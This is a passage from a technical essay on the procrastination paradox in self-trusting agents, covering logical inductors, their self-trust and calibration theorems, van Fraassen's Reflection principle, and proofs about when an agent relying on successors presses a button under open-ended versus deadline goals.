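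A deadline prevents endless deferral only if the agent knows which day is the last. ℙ can assign probability 1 to there being a last day and still assign probability 0 to each ordinary day being the last. The deadline then falls on a non-standard day, and the agent waits for it forever.

The chain of deferral can also end without a fixed date. A relation is *well-founded* if no sequence of steps along it goes on forever. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* observes that the argument for waiting is an induction without a base case, which is possible only when the relation between an agent and its successors isn't well-founded. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds a well-founded relation into its successors, some agent eventually presses the button.

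A simple way to prevent endless deferral is to attach a counter to the task. Every stage that passes the task on must lower the counter by at least 1, and a stage that receives it at 0 must act. The first stage can let the second choose the starting number, after the second has learned how long the job is likely to take. The delay then has no upper limit on day 1, but the countdown is still certain to finish.

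The stack of theories that allowed seven rewrites is an order of this kind, but the agent gradually used up its trust in successors. A separate counter for each task would avoid that, but the agent would need a reliable way to tell whether a task is new. Otherwise a stage could describe the old task slightly differently and restart the count.

A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* asks for something similar without a counter. For every decision, some particular version of the agent should have done the checking "rather than passing the buck". The commenter considers a proof-based design called model polymorphism a step in the right direction. An agent of this type trusts an exact copy of itself about later decisions but not about the current one. It passes both the Löbian and the procrastination tests, but it trusts its copies on only some of its goals. At the MIRI workshop, Fallenstein and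 another participant tried to adapt the idea to reflective probabilities.

### Does it matter if no agent lives forever?

Another commenter on Taylor's post doubted that infinite buck-passing could happen in real life, and asked whether infinity, rather than self-trust, was the problem. Infinity alone can cause procrastination. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a game in which a player starts with $2 and at each turn may quit or toss a coin. Heads multiplies the winnings by some number greater than 2. Tails on toss k wipes them out, costs the player a further $k and ends the game.

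Suppose the multiplier is 3. Quitting at the start is worth $2, while tossing once and then quitting is worth $2.50 on average. After one head, quitting is worth $6, while tossing once more and then quitting is worth $8 on average. Tossing always looks better, so a player who maximises expected winnings never quits and is certain to lose everything eventually. This happens even if the player has no beliefs about a successor's reasoning. Discounting by 0.9 per toss doesn't prevent it, because the possible winnings grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

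The same commenter also gave the best defence of the button problem they could find. They argued that people see at once, even in the infinite case, that somebody has to press the button for it to get pressed. The formal agents miss this, so they don't capture how people reason about such cases, and we should want that captured before we rely on an artificial agent's reasoning. Taylor's own defence is that designers would like an endless series of AI systems in which each trusts the next, and the button problem shows that the obvious ways of getting one produce false beliefs.

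Taylor's argument is better, since people's intuitions about infinite cases are often poor. But open-ended goals also arise more easily in practice than the objection implies. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) discusses a sender that has to transmit one bit over a line that delivers every message after exactly five rounds. The sender sends the bit ten times if it repeats the message until it receives an acknowledgement, and five times if it stops once it knows that the bit has arrived. Sending it once should be enough, so it seems natural to write the program as "send the bit unless you know that it will eventually arrive".

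No protocol can follow that instruction. If the sender ever sends the bit, it knows the bit will arrive, so it shouldn't send it. If it never sends the bit, it should. The instruction appeared in a draft of a book that Halpern and Moses wrote with two colleagues, and they didn't notice the problem for months.

In their repair, the sender asks whether the bit would arrive even if it sent nothing now. After one message the answer is yes, so the sender stops. For the button, the answer depends on what tomorrow's stage would do if today's stage didn't press. If tomorrow's stage would make up for it, today's stage waits, and tomorrow's stage can reason the same way. If no later stage would make up for it, today's stage presses. The repair therefore helps only if the agent doesn't count on its successors to catch up.

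Circular trust can also go wrong without an infinite future. *Vingean Reflection* lists the problem of an agent that sees an exact copy of itself take some action. The agent knows that its copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it would like to take the same action without repeating the proof. A commenter illustrates the danger with a perfectly reliable predictor that tells the agent it is about to take a certain action. The agent concludes that the action must be safe and takes it, which makes the prediction true. The action could have been anything, since no version of the agent ever checked whether it was safe.

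All of these repairs keep the threshold argument's assumption that tomorrow's stage has the same probabilities as today's. A logical inductor's beliefs change every day, so an agent that uses one has to decide how much to trust its future beliefs.

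## In what sense does a logical inductor trust its future beliefs?

A logical inductor trusts its future beliefs in two respects. Its probability for a sentence today is about equal to the probability it expects to have later. And if it assumes that its later probability will be high, it already assigns the sentence a high probability. In both cases the error shrinks to 0 over time, though it may be large on any particular day. Neither property guarantees that the later beliefs will be correct.

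These properties, and the others that *Logical Induction* proves, follow from the single requirement that nobody with limited computing time can make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner.

### A market in sentences

Every sentence φ has shares, each worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price ℙₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 and has to buy or sell shares of φ at that price. The price serves as the reasoner's probability for φ, so a price of $0.75 means a probability of 75%. Unlike a reflective distribution, these prices don't have to obey the laws of probability on any given day.

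A *deductive process* outputs a growing list of theorems of T. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. An assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences is a *plausible world* on day n if it agrees with the list so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. The plausible worlds include many that later theorems will rule out.

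A *trader* is a strategy that looks at the prices up to the present day and places orders. It is *efficient* if the time it needs to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains have none, when we value its holdings in every world that is plausible at the time. The definition is then:

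> A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

A logical inductor can't keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day. If it did, a trader could buy one share a day. The trader would risk $0.50 on each share until the theorem appeared on the list. From then on, every share would be worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader would gain $0.50 a day forever.

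A trader can also profit from sentences that T never settles. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The older arguments for the laws of probability also use betting, but they require a reasoner to be safe from every bookmaker. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* points out, a bookmaker can then win just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Only a reasoner that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would be safe. A program can meet the requirement if it is restricted to efficient traders.

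### Finding the prices

Prices and traders' orders depend on each other. To ensure that some prices satisfy both dependencies, the definition requires every trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a trader buys 0.7 − q shares of φ when the price is q, and sells if that number is negative. It does nothing at a price of 0.7, so the reasoner can safely post that price. If a trader instead jumped from buying to selling at 0.7, there might be no safe price.

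*Logical Induction* turns this idea into an algorithm, which does the following on day n:

1. List the first n efficient traders. The full list comes from pairing every program with every possible time limit and ignoring any program that doesn't produce a valid strategy in time.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a version that scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
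3. Add all these versions together, giving version b of trader k the weight 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most $2, and it exploits the market if any trader on the full list does.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Step 4 always succeeds, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. If the trader would still buy a share at one of these prices, that price must be 1, and if it would still sell, the price must be 0. Neither trade can make a profit. Prices close enough to these keep the gain to at most 2^(−n), and the program can find them by trial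 and error because the combined trader deals in only finitely many sentences each day.

Over all days, the combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market. The existence proof for reflective distributions also used a fixed point, but it had to satisfy infinitely many sentences at once and gave no way to compute the answer. A logical inductor handles a finite part of the problem each day.

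The algorithm is far too slow to use. No program can compute in advance how many days it will take for the price of each provable sentence to rise above 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and stay there. If one could, we could use it to decide whether T proves a given sentence by waiting for either a proof or a price too low for a provable sentence on that date. No program can decide this for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

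### What the criterion guarantees

Say that T *decides* a sentence if T either proves or refutes it. For a consistent T, every logical inductor has the following properties:

- *Coherence in the limit.* The price of each sentence φ approaches a limit ℙ∞(φ), and these limits form a coherent distribution.
- *Provability induction.* If an efficient program lists the sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and T proves all of them, then ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. If T refutes all of them, ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.
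- *Recurring calibration.* Suppose an efficient program lists sentences that T decides, and the price ℙₙ(φₙ) is between a and b on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true sentences on those days settles down, it settles between a and b.
- *Recurring unbiasedness.* For such a list, the average difference between price and truth comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If the average settles down, it settles at 0.
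- *Non-dogmatism.* If T doesn't prove φ, then ℙ∞(φ) < 1. If T doesn't refute φ, then ℙ∞(φ) > 0.

By provability induction, a logical inductor can become confident of provable claims before their proofs are found. Suppose a program takes longer to run on each successive input and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although T can't prove this in general. For each n, T can prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program to the end. This might take one day for the first input, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. Yet for large enough n, the inductor is confident of the nth claim by day n. If its price for the nth claim on day n were below 0.99 for infinitely many n, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at that price, wait for the proof and make at least a cent.

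Unbiasedness can be written as a formula. Let Thm(φ) be 1 if T proves φ and 0 otherwise. The formula is

[w₁(ℙ₁(φ₁) − Thm(φ₁)) + … + wₙ(ℙₙ(φₙ) − Thm(φₙ))] / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where the weights w, each between 0 and 1, pick out which days to count. They may depend continuously on the prices, and their sum must grow without limit. Calibration is the special case in which the weights pick out the days when the price is between a and b.

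The average difference between price and truth doesn't always converge. *Logical Induction* describes a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which the sentences of each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether some extremely remote digit of π is even. If no efficient method predicts the digit, the inductor prices the sentences at about 0.5. After the cluster of 1,000, at least 90% of the sentences so far might be true, and after the cluster of 10,000, at least 90% might be false. The average difference then swings from about −0.4 to 0.4, passing through 0. It always approaches 0 if the inductor gets *good feedback*, which means that the weighted average includes only sentences spaced far enough apart for an efficient program to work out each answer before the next prediction is due.

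Calibration and unbiasedness apply only to sentences that T decides. If T neither proves nor refutes φ, then Thm is 0 for both φ and its negation. The formula would treat both as false, so the inductor would appear biased for giving them probabilities that add up to 1. A trader could also never collect on a share of either sentence, because on every day some plausible worlds make φ true and others make it false.

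For these sentences, the only guarantee is non-dogmatism. Suppose T doesn't refute φ, but φ's price falls toward 0. A trader with $1 can buy one share when the price drops below $0.50, another when it drops below $0.25, another below $0.125, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but the total value of its shares grows without limit in the plausible worlds where φ is true. The price therefore has to stop falling somewhere above 0.

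### No expected change on average

We need the expected value of an uncertain quantity to state what the inductor expects to believe later. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that T proves to have exactly one value, such as the output of a long computation. Its expected value on day n, written 𝔼ₙ(X), is the average of the inductor's probabilities that X is above 0, above 1/n, above 2/n, and so on up to (n − 1)/n. The inductor is a program, so the probability it will assign to a sentence on a future day is also such a quantity.

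A *deferral function* f chooses the future day. It must satisfy two conditions:

- f(n) is later than n.
- Some program computes f(n) in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of f(n).

Both n + 30 and 2ⁿ qualify. The second condition lets a trader that bets on day n recognise day f(n) when it comes.

Write m for f(n), and let an efficient program list the quantities X₁, X₂, and so on. The theorem on expected future expectations is

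> 𝔼ₙ(Xₙ) ≈ 𝔼ₙ("𝔼ₘ(Xₙ)"),

where ≈ means that the difference approaches 0 as n grows. The quotation marks show that today's inductor is considering a description of its later calculation, which it usually has no time to carry out. If Xₙ is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, the theorem becomes a statement about probabilities, which *Logical Induction* calls "no expected net update":

> ℙₙ(φₙ) ≈ 𝔼ₙ("ℙₘ(φₙ)").

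Suppose today's price of φ is 0.8, and the inductor is practically certain that next month's price will be either 0.9 or 0.6. For the average to equal today's price, it must give 0.9 a probability of 2/3 and 0.6 a probability of 1/3. The inductor can be sure that the price will change, but it can't expect the price to rise or fall on average.

If it gave each price a probability of 1/2 instead, its expected price for next month would be 0.75, while it would charge 0.80 today. A trader could then sell a share of φ today and buy a "price ticket" for 0.75. The ticket is a bundle of small shares in "next month's price is above 0", "next month's price is above 1/n", and so on, which together pay approximately next month's price. Next month the trader buys back the share.

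| Next month's price | Sell φ today | Buy the ticket | Ticket pays | Buy φ back | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.80 | −0.75 | +0.90 | −0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | +0.80 | −0.75 | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0.05 |

The trader never has to find out whether φ is true, so the argument works even if T doesn't decide φ. One such mistake costs the reasoner only five cents. The criterion allows any finite number of them, because a trader could make unlimited profits only if the mismatch kept recurring.

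### Deferring to a later belief

Agreement on average is a fairly weak condition. In the example, the inductor might give φ a probability of 1 if next month's price is 0.6, but only 0.7 if it is 0.9. Its probability today would still be 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.7, or 0.8, even though a higher later price would be evidence against φ. Another theorem rules this out by weighting some possible later prices more than others. If w is any number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m, the truth value of φ times w has about the same expected value today as the later price times w.

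If w is 1 when next month's price is 0.9 and 0 when it is 0.6, the expected value of the later price times w is 2/3 × 0.9, or 0.6. The probability that φ is true *and* the later price is 0.9 must therefore be about 0.6. Dividing this by 2/3, the probability that the later price is 0.9, gives the inductor's current probability for φ conditional on that price, which is about 90%. The same calculation gives about 60% conditional on a later price of 0.6.

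The self-trust theorem applies this reasoning to later prices above a threshold p. It uses a softened test, which we can write as Soft(ℙₘ(φ) > p). The test has a small width δ and gives

- 0 if the later price is at or below p;
- 1 if it is above p + δ;
- a value that rises steadily from 0 to 1 in between.

The theorem is that, in the limit,

> 𝔼ₙ(φₙ × Soft(ℙₘ(φₙ) > p)) is at least p × 𝔼ₙ(Soft(ℙₘ(φₙ) > p)),

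where φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. With p = 0.85 and δ = 0.01, the test gives 1 for a later price of 0.9 and 0 for 0.6. The left side is then 0.6, and the right side is 0.85 × 2/3, or about 0.57.

Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later consider φ at least 85% likely, it would consider φ at least 85% likely now, even if it had thought φ improbable before. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC can't make the corresponding inference from "my successor will prove φ" to φ, because of Löb's theorem.

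### The softened threshold and the liar

A sharp threshold would make the self-trust theorem false. Let φₙ be equivalent to "on day m, the price of φₙ is below 0.5". If the price on day m is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false by definition. So today's inductor should assign φₙ a probability close to 0 conditional on such a price, whereas the theorem would require at least 0.5. The later price is predictably wrong in that case, so the inductor has good reason not to defer to it.

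The softened test gives almost no weight to prices just above 0.5. For this sentence, the left side of the theorem is 0, because φₙ is false whenever the test's value is above 0. The right side must therefore also approach 0, so the inductor expects its later price to exceed 0.5 by much less than δ, if at all. It considers φₙ about 50% likely if it learns only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, but almost certainly false if it learns that the price will be exactly 0.5.

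The liar sentence about the current day works in a similar way. Let χₙ be equivalent to "on day n, the price of χₙ is below 0.8". If the price were well below 0.8 on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were well above 0.8 on infinitely many days, they would profit by selling. *Logical Induction* proves that ℙₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.8. As it does, the price gets so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

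The inductor avoids a contradiction because it never has to predict its own price exactly. Traders' bets must vary continuously with the price, so they can't exploit arbitrarily small differences, such as the one between 0.7999 and 0.8. The inductor's knowledge of its own prices improves without limit, but it never becomes exact enough for a liar sentence to create a contradiction.

The reflective distribution also gives such a sentence a probability of 0.8, but it has to put some weight on the sentence's probability differing from 0.8 by less than any ordinary fraction. The inductor's price for χₙ on day n is a definite fraction, so any gap between it and 0.8 is an ordinary number. χₙ is therefore either true or false, and the deductive process eventually shows which. The price of χₙ then goes to 1 or 0. Unbiasedness applies to these sentences because T decides them, so the proportion that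 are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

### The Reflection principle

Philosophers have debated a similar demand since Bas van Fraassen proposed his *Reflection* principle in 1984. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it as

> Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Here Cr₀ is a person's present degree of belief, Cr₁ is their later one, and the bar means "given that". Anyone who obeys Reflection treats their later self as an expert on everything.

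Van Fraassen's argument for it also relies on bets. Suppose someone is 60% confident of A given that they will be 90% confident of A tomorrow, and thinks there is a 1/2 chance of that. A bettor buys a ticket from them for $0.60 that pays $1 if A is true, with a refund if their confidence tomorrow isn't 90%. The bettor also bets them $0.15 at even odds that it won't be 90%. If it is, the bettor sells the ticket back for $0.90, gaining $0.30 on the ticket and losing $0.15 on the side bet. If it isn't, the bettor gets the refund and wins $0.15 on the side bet, so the bettor gains $0.15 either way.

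But obeying the principle sometimes seems foolish. In one case that Briggs collects, from David Christensen, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it should not become 99% confident now. In a case from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti knows they will later forget this meal and remember only that they have spaghetti 10% of the time. They should not lower their present confidence that they are eating spaghetti to 10%.

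Briggs argues that Reflection applies only to someone who is certain that they will *conditionalise* (update by the standard rule for conditional probabilities) and that what they take to be evidence will be true. With some idealising assumptions, this qualified principle follows from the laws of probability. For everyone else, Briggs subtracts from the future probability r the amount by which the person expects r to overstate their evidence. For example, a magician can convince you completely of whatever he reports about a coin toss, but you are only 90% sure that he knows the result. If you learn that he will convince you that it landed heads, you should now be 95% confident of heads, a correction of 0.05, since even a guess would be right half the time.

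On this account, someone whose beliefs don't contradict one another can still lose money to van Fraassen's bettor because they suspect their later beliefs will be faulty. Briggs calls this suspicion self-doubt, and someone who has been slipped a drug can have excellent reasons for it.

The theorems on logical inductors establish something like Reflection differently. An inductor can't be certain that it will conditionalise in the standard way, because that rule assumes beliefs that already obey the laws of probability. Its deference comes from the betting criterion instead, and is only approximate. The criterion also rules out the drug case. If the inductor priced sentences that T refutes at 0.99 on infinitely many days that an efficient trader could pick out, the trader could sell them at that price and profit once the refutations arrived.

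The theorem is therefore about a reasoner whose later beliefs are already guaranteed to be reasonable in the long run. It would not apply to a machine that ran a logical inductor today but expected somebody to tamper with its memory tonight, because tomorrow's beliefs would come from some other program. That machine would need a correction like Briggs's, and would have to estimate how large that correction should be.

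### Can a sensible reasoner violate Reflection?

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, argue that the answer depends on whether the reasoner knows its own beliefs. They use the version of Reflection that compares a present belief with the *average* expected later one, as "no expected net update" does. For example, an agent about to see a fair coin tossed will become certain of heads if it lands heads, but will fail to update and stay at 50% if it lands tails. Its present confidence in heads is 0.5, but its expected later confidence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

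A bookmaker can exploit this if the agent posts prices. The bookmaker buys a ticket on heads for $0.50 today. If the agent's price tomorrow is $1, the coin landed heads, so the bookmaker collects $1 on the ticket. If the price is still $0.50, the coin landed tails, so the bookmaker sells the agent two worthless tickets for $0.50 each. The bookmaker makes $0.50 in both cases.

The agent could protect itself by noticing its own price. If it saw that it was about to post $0.50, it could infer that the coin had landed tails. It would then know the result either way, and it would stop violating Reflection as soon as it acted. If an agent *does* know its own beliefs and still remains at 50% after tails, it must have started to take seriously a possibility that it had earlier ruled out, that the coin landed heads without its noticing. Zollman and Dorst show that a bookmaker can beat this agent even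 by fixing all the bets in advance, which isn't possible against the agent that doesn't know its own beliefs.

A logical inductor is much like the agent that posts prices, because traders can see its prices each day and respond to them. It also learns its own prices with a margin of error that shrinks over time. Not knowing its own beliefs therefore becomes less and less of an excuse for violating Reflection, which fits the theorem that its violations die out.

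Zollman and Dorst also describe a more practical kind of trust. They say an agent *values* its later beliefs if, for any choice among gambles, it would be at least as happy to let its later self choose. Suppose the inductor in the earlier example can buy a share of φ for $0.70 either today or next month. Buying today has an expected profit of $0.10. Waiting has an expected profit of 2/3 × $0.20, or about $0.13, because next month's inductor buys if its probability is 0.9 and declines if it is 0.6.

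For agents that obey the laws of probability and know their own beliefs, valuing one's later beliefs is equivalent to obeying Reflection. An inductor meets those conditions only in the limit, so the equivalence doesn't hold exactly for it. The gambles are also a special case, because the choice doesn't affect whether φ is true. Trusting a successor to act requires more, since its action may determine whether the goal is achieved.

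### Trust is not accuracy

The inductor in the example expects to be more accurate next month. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. For a probability of 0.8, the expected value of this measure is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Next month the expected value will be 0.09 if the probability is 0.9 and 0.24 if it is 0.6, for an average of 0.14. But this calculation uses only the inductor's own probabilities, so it provides no independent evidence that the inductor's beliefs will improve.

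The self-trust theorems concern only prices on different days, and any price that never changes satisfies them perfectly. Suppose T doesn't decide φ, and the price of φ has settled at 0.98. The inductor expects the price to be about 0.98 next month and, assuming it will be, considers φ about 98% likely. It would trust its future beliefs just as fully if the price had settled at 0.02, so we can't use that trust to judge which price is nearer the truth.

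For example, let T be Peano arithmetic, and let g be any computable function, however fast it grows. *Logical Induction* proves that, as n grows, the inductor's probability on day n that T has no proof of a contradiction in g(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. But T can't prove its own consistency, so by non-dogmatism the inductor always assigns some probability to there being a proof of a contradiction of some length, even though none exists.

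The reflective distribution was likewise right about the button on each day but wrong about whether it would ever be pressed. The inductor's self-trust doesn't rule out this combination of beliefs. Only calibration and unbiasedness connect its prices to the facts, and they can correct a mistaken belief that some later stage will press the button only when T eventually decides whether one will.

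## Does calibration over time make a logical inductor press?

The answer depends on whether the goal has a deadline. If each stage relies on somebody pressing *eventually*, an agent built on a logical inductor presses on at most finitely many days, then waits forever. If each stage relies on somebody pressing *within ten days*, the agent presses on infinitely many days. Both answers follow from theorems in *Logical Induction* by short derivations, whose assumptions are worth checking.

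Using an inductor in this way is natural. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes logical induction as one way for an agent to assign probabilities to what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available. The survey's example is predicting whether an opponent will cooperate. A stage that has to predict whether a later stage will press faces the same problem, except that the later stage uses the same inductor.

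Let T be Peano arithmetic and ℙ a logical inductor over it. As before, B(n+1) is the sentence "some stage presses on day n+1 or later". On day n, stage n presses exactly when the probability ℙₙ(B(n+1)) is below θ, a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. This rule refers to a sentence about stages that follow the same rule, and the diagonal lemma again makes such a circular definition possible.

An important difference between the inductor and the reflective distribution is that a program computes the inductor's prices. Anyone can find out what stage n does by running the program long enough, and T can prove the result. T can therefore settle any question about finitely many stages, but perhaps not one about all of them.

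### The open-ended goal

1. Suppose infinitely many stages press. Then every B(n+1) is true, and T can prove each one by running the later stages until one presses.
2. An efficient program can list B(2), B(3), B(4) and so on, because only the number changes. By provability induction, ℙₙ(B(n+1)) approaches 1.
3. From some day on, the price is therefore above θ and no stage presses, which contradicts line 1.

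So only finitely many stages press. Let N be the day of the last press, or 0 if there is none. Every stage after day N waits, so the price it sees is at least θ, and the sentence it relies on is false.

Unlike the derivation for the reflective distribution, this one doesn't assume that tomorrow's stage has the same beliefs as today's, or that any stage knows its own probabilities. Its conclusion is also weaker. A stage with a reflective distribution can never doubt that a later stage will press, while an inductor's early stages may doubt it and press on each of the first thousand days. This can't continue forever, because the inductor would learn the pattern and later stages would rely on it instead of pressing.

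T can verify that any particular stage after day N waited, so for each later n it proves that B(n+1) is equivalent to B(N+1). All these sentences therefore have the same limiting price, L. By the persistence of knowledge theorem in *Logical Induction*, the price at each stage, ℙₙ(B(n+1)), also approaches L, so L is at least θ. Non-dogmatism keeps L below 1, because Peano arithmetic doesn't prove the false sentence B(N+1). With θ = 0.95, for example, the agent might remain about 96% confident of a later press forever.

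### Why no trader profits from the mistake

A trader that sells one share of the false sentence B(n+1) every day at $0.96 doesn't exploit the market, because its possible loss grows without limit. After a thousand days, the trader is $960 ahead if nobody ever presses. But in a plausible world where some later stage presses, it owes $1 on every share and is $40 behind. That possible loss grows by four cents a day.

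A more cautious trader that can afford to lose only $1 has to stop after 25 shares, so it can gain at most $24. Spreading the sales over different days doesn't help, because the sentences are equivalent, so the shares all win or lose together.

The trader's risk would disappear if T ever refuted one of the sentences, but it never does:

1. Suppose T refutes B(n+1) for some n. Each later sentence B(m+1) implies B(n+1), so T refutes all of those too.
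2. By provability induction, their prices approach 0.
3. The prices eventually fall below θ, so some stage after day n presses. T can prove that it does, which contradicts the refutation in line 1.

"No stage presses after day N" is therefore true, but T can't prove it. T can't refute the mistaken belief because any refutation would lead to a press and so would be wrong.

The inductor's beliefs about particular periods are much more accurate. Let g be any computable function with g(n) greater than n, however fast it grows. After day N, T refutes each sentence "some stage presses after day n and by day g(n)", so the prices of these sentences approach 0. The agent becomes almost certain that nobody will press in the next million days, or the next 2ⁿ days, but stays about 96% confident that somebody will press at some point.

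*Logical Induction* proves a similar result for programs that never halt. Even if T can't prove that these programs run forever, the inductor learns not to expect them to halt within any computable number of steps. A program that searches for a press after day N is one of them.

Calibration doesn't correct the belief because it applies only to sentences that T decides, and T decides none of the sentences that the stages after day N rely on. The agent is at least 95% confident every day and wrong every day, but this doesn't violate the calibration theorem.

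Self-trust holds throughout and supports waiting. If today's stage learns that tomorrow's stage will wait, then tomorrow's stage must assign a probability of at least 0.95 to a still later press. The self-trust theorem, applied with a threshold slightly below 0.95, implies that today's stage should consider such a press at least about 95% likely. This is a probabilistic form of line 4 of the original argument, where a stage infers from its successor's confidence that its successor is right.

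### Can the agent fail to press even once?

"Finitely many presses" can mean none. It might also mean a thousand, which would be fine because the button needs only one. The proof uses the surprising fact that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its market prices on finitely many days. *Logical Induction* gives the example of ruining every belief on day 23 by setting all prices to 0.

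For θ = 0.95, we can construct an inductor whose stages never press:

1. Start with any logical inductor and apply the first derivation with a threshold of 0.97. This gives a false sentence σ, "some stage presses after day N", whose limiting price is at least 0.97. In effect, σ is the claim that a certain search will succeed.
2. Now define a new agent with threshold 0.95 and a modified market. Each day, if the search hasn't succeeded yet, raise the price of "some later stage of the new agent presses" to 0.95 whenever it is lower. If the search has succeeded, set that price to 0. The new agent's stages then press only once the search has succeeded.
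3. T proves that if σ is true, some later stage of the new agent presses. The original market's price for such a press must therefore eventually stay above 0.96 without any help.
4. So the modified market differs from the original on only finitely many days, and is a logical inductor. Since σ is false, the search never succeeds and no stage ever presses.

The same construction works for any θ below 1. The guarantees of the logical induction criterion therefore do not rule out endless deferral in the strict sense, where the agent never presses.

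The result changes if the threshold rises. Suppose stage n uses the threshold 1 − 0.05/n, which is 0.95 on day 1, 0.995 on day 10, and approaches 1. If the presses stopped, the price would approach some L below 1, as before. The threshold would eventually exceed the price, and a stage would press. Therefore, infinitely many stages press, and each stage that waits is right to expect a later press. A fixed threshold of exactly 1 works for the same reason.

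Neither change helps an agent with a reflective distribution, because it becomes completely certain of a later press. The inductor always keeps a little doubt about a sentence that T can't prove, so a rising threshold eventually exceeds the inductor's probability for that sentence.

The drawback is that the agent has to act against its own estimates. If pressing lowers utility by 0.05 and the agent is 98% confident of a later press, it values waiting at 0.98 and pressing at 0.95. With a threshold of 0.995, it presses anyway because its confidence is below the threshold. An agent that maximised expected utility would follow the rising threshold only if the loss from pressing shrank toward 0.

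### A ten-day deadline

Now let C(n) be the sentence "some stage presses between day n+1 and day n+10", and let stage n press exactly when ℙₙ(C(n)) is below θ. There is still no last day, since each stage's deadline is one day later than the previous stage's. But T can now settle each C(n), because running the ten stages after stage n shows whether any of them presses.

1. Suppose the presses stop after day N. Then C(n) is false for every n from N onwards, and T refutes it.
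2. By provability induction, ℙₙ(C(n)) approaches 0.
3. The price eventually falls below θ, so a stage presses, which contradicts line 1.

So infinitely many stages press. The same theorem that made pressing stop in the open-ended case makes it resume here, because T can refute a false promise to press within ten days.

The deadline also makes accurate prediction possible. No pattern of pressing and waiting fits the open-ended rule "press exactly when no later stage will", but pressing every eleventh day fits the ten-day version. A stage that presses is right that nobody would press in the next ten days, and every other stage is right that somebody will.

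Some logical inductor follows this schedule forever. We can build one by taking any logical inductor and correcting its price for C(n) whenever that price would make a stage break the schedule. The schedule determines which of the sentences are true, and an efficient program can list them, so the uncorrected prices eventually stay on the right side of θ. Only finitely many corrections are needed, so the result is still a logical inductor.

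Other inductors may be less regular, but unbiasedness limits how rarely they press. Let d be the proportion of days so far on which a stage pressed. Each press makes C(n) true for at most ten values of n, so the proportion of true sentences is at most about 10d. The average price is at least θ(1 − d), because every waiting stage sees a price of at least θ. By recurring unbiasedness, the two averages come arbitrarily close infinitely often. At those times,

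10d is at least about θ(1 − d), so d is at least about θ/(10 + θ).

For θ = 0.95, this is 8.7% of days, or about one in 11.5, only slightly less often than the perfect schedule. But the theorem allows longer idle spells.

Calibration also ties the waiting stages' confidence to how often a press follows. The relevant days are those when the price is above 0.95, with less weight given to days when it is only just above. If the total weight of these days grows without limit and the weighted proportion followed by a press within ten days converges, that proportion matches the weighted average price. Stages that wait because they are 97% confident are then right about 97% of the time.

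There is a complication when the price stays extremely close to θ = 0.95. The weights must vary continuously with the price, so they may be unable to separate days just above 0.95 (when the stage waits) from days just below it (when the stage presses). Calibration then applies only to both kinds of day combined. For example, presses might look random, with an independent 26% chance each day. The chance of a press within any ten days would then be 95%, and the price could stay near 0.95 indefinitely.

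A reflective distribution benefits less from a rolling deadline. With θ = 0.95, it can give every C(n) a probability of exactly 0.95. It does this by giving probability 0.95 to all these values being very slightly below 0.95, in which case every stage presses, and probability 0.05 to their being exactly 0.95, in which case none does. They are in fact exactly 0.95, so no stage ever presses. The inductor can't stay uncertain in this way because its price is an ordinary fraction, so T can prove which side of θ it is on. If nobody presses for ten days, T can also prove that the promise was false.

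The number ten is arbitrary. The deadline for stage n could be day n + 1,000,000 or day 2ⁿ, and infinitely many stages would still press, though perhaps with very long gaps between them. A designer who only wants the button pressed eventually could therefore give each stage a deadline goal, which would also achieve the open-ended goal. Like discounting, this replaces the original goal with one whose failure can eventually be observed, but here each stage's goal covers only what happens by its own deadline.

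A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously. The contrast partly supports that view, since the inductor's mistake lasts only when the goal has no deadline. But the inductor gives no sign that it has gone wrong.

### A single button, or a single day

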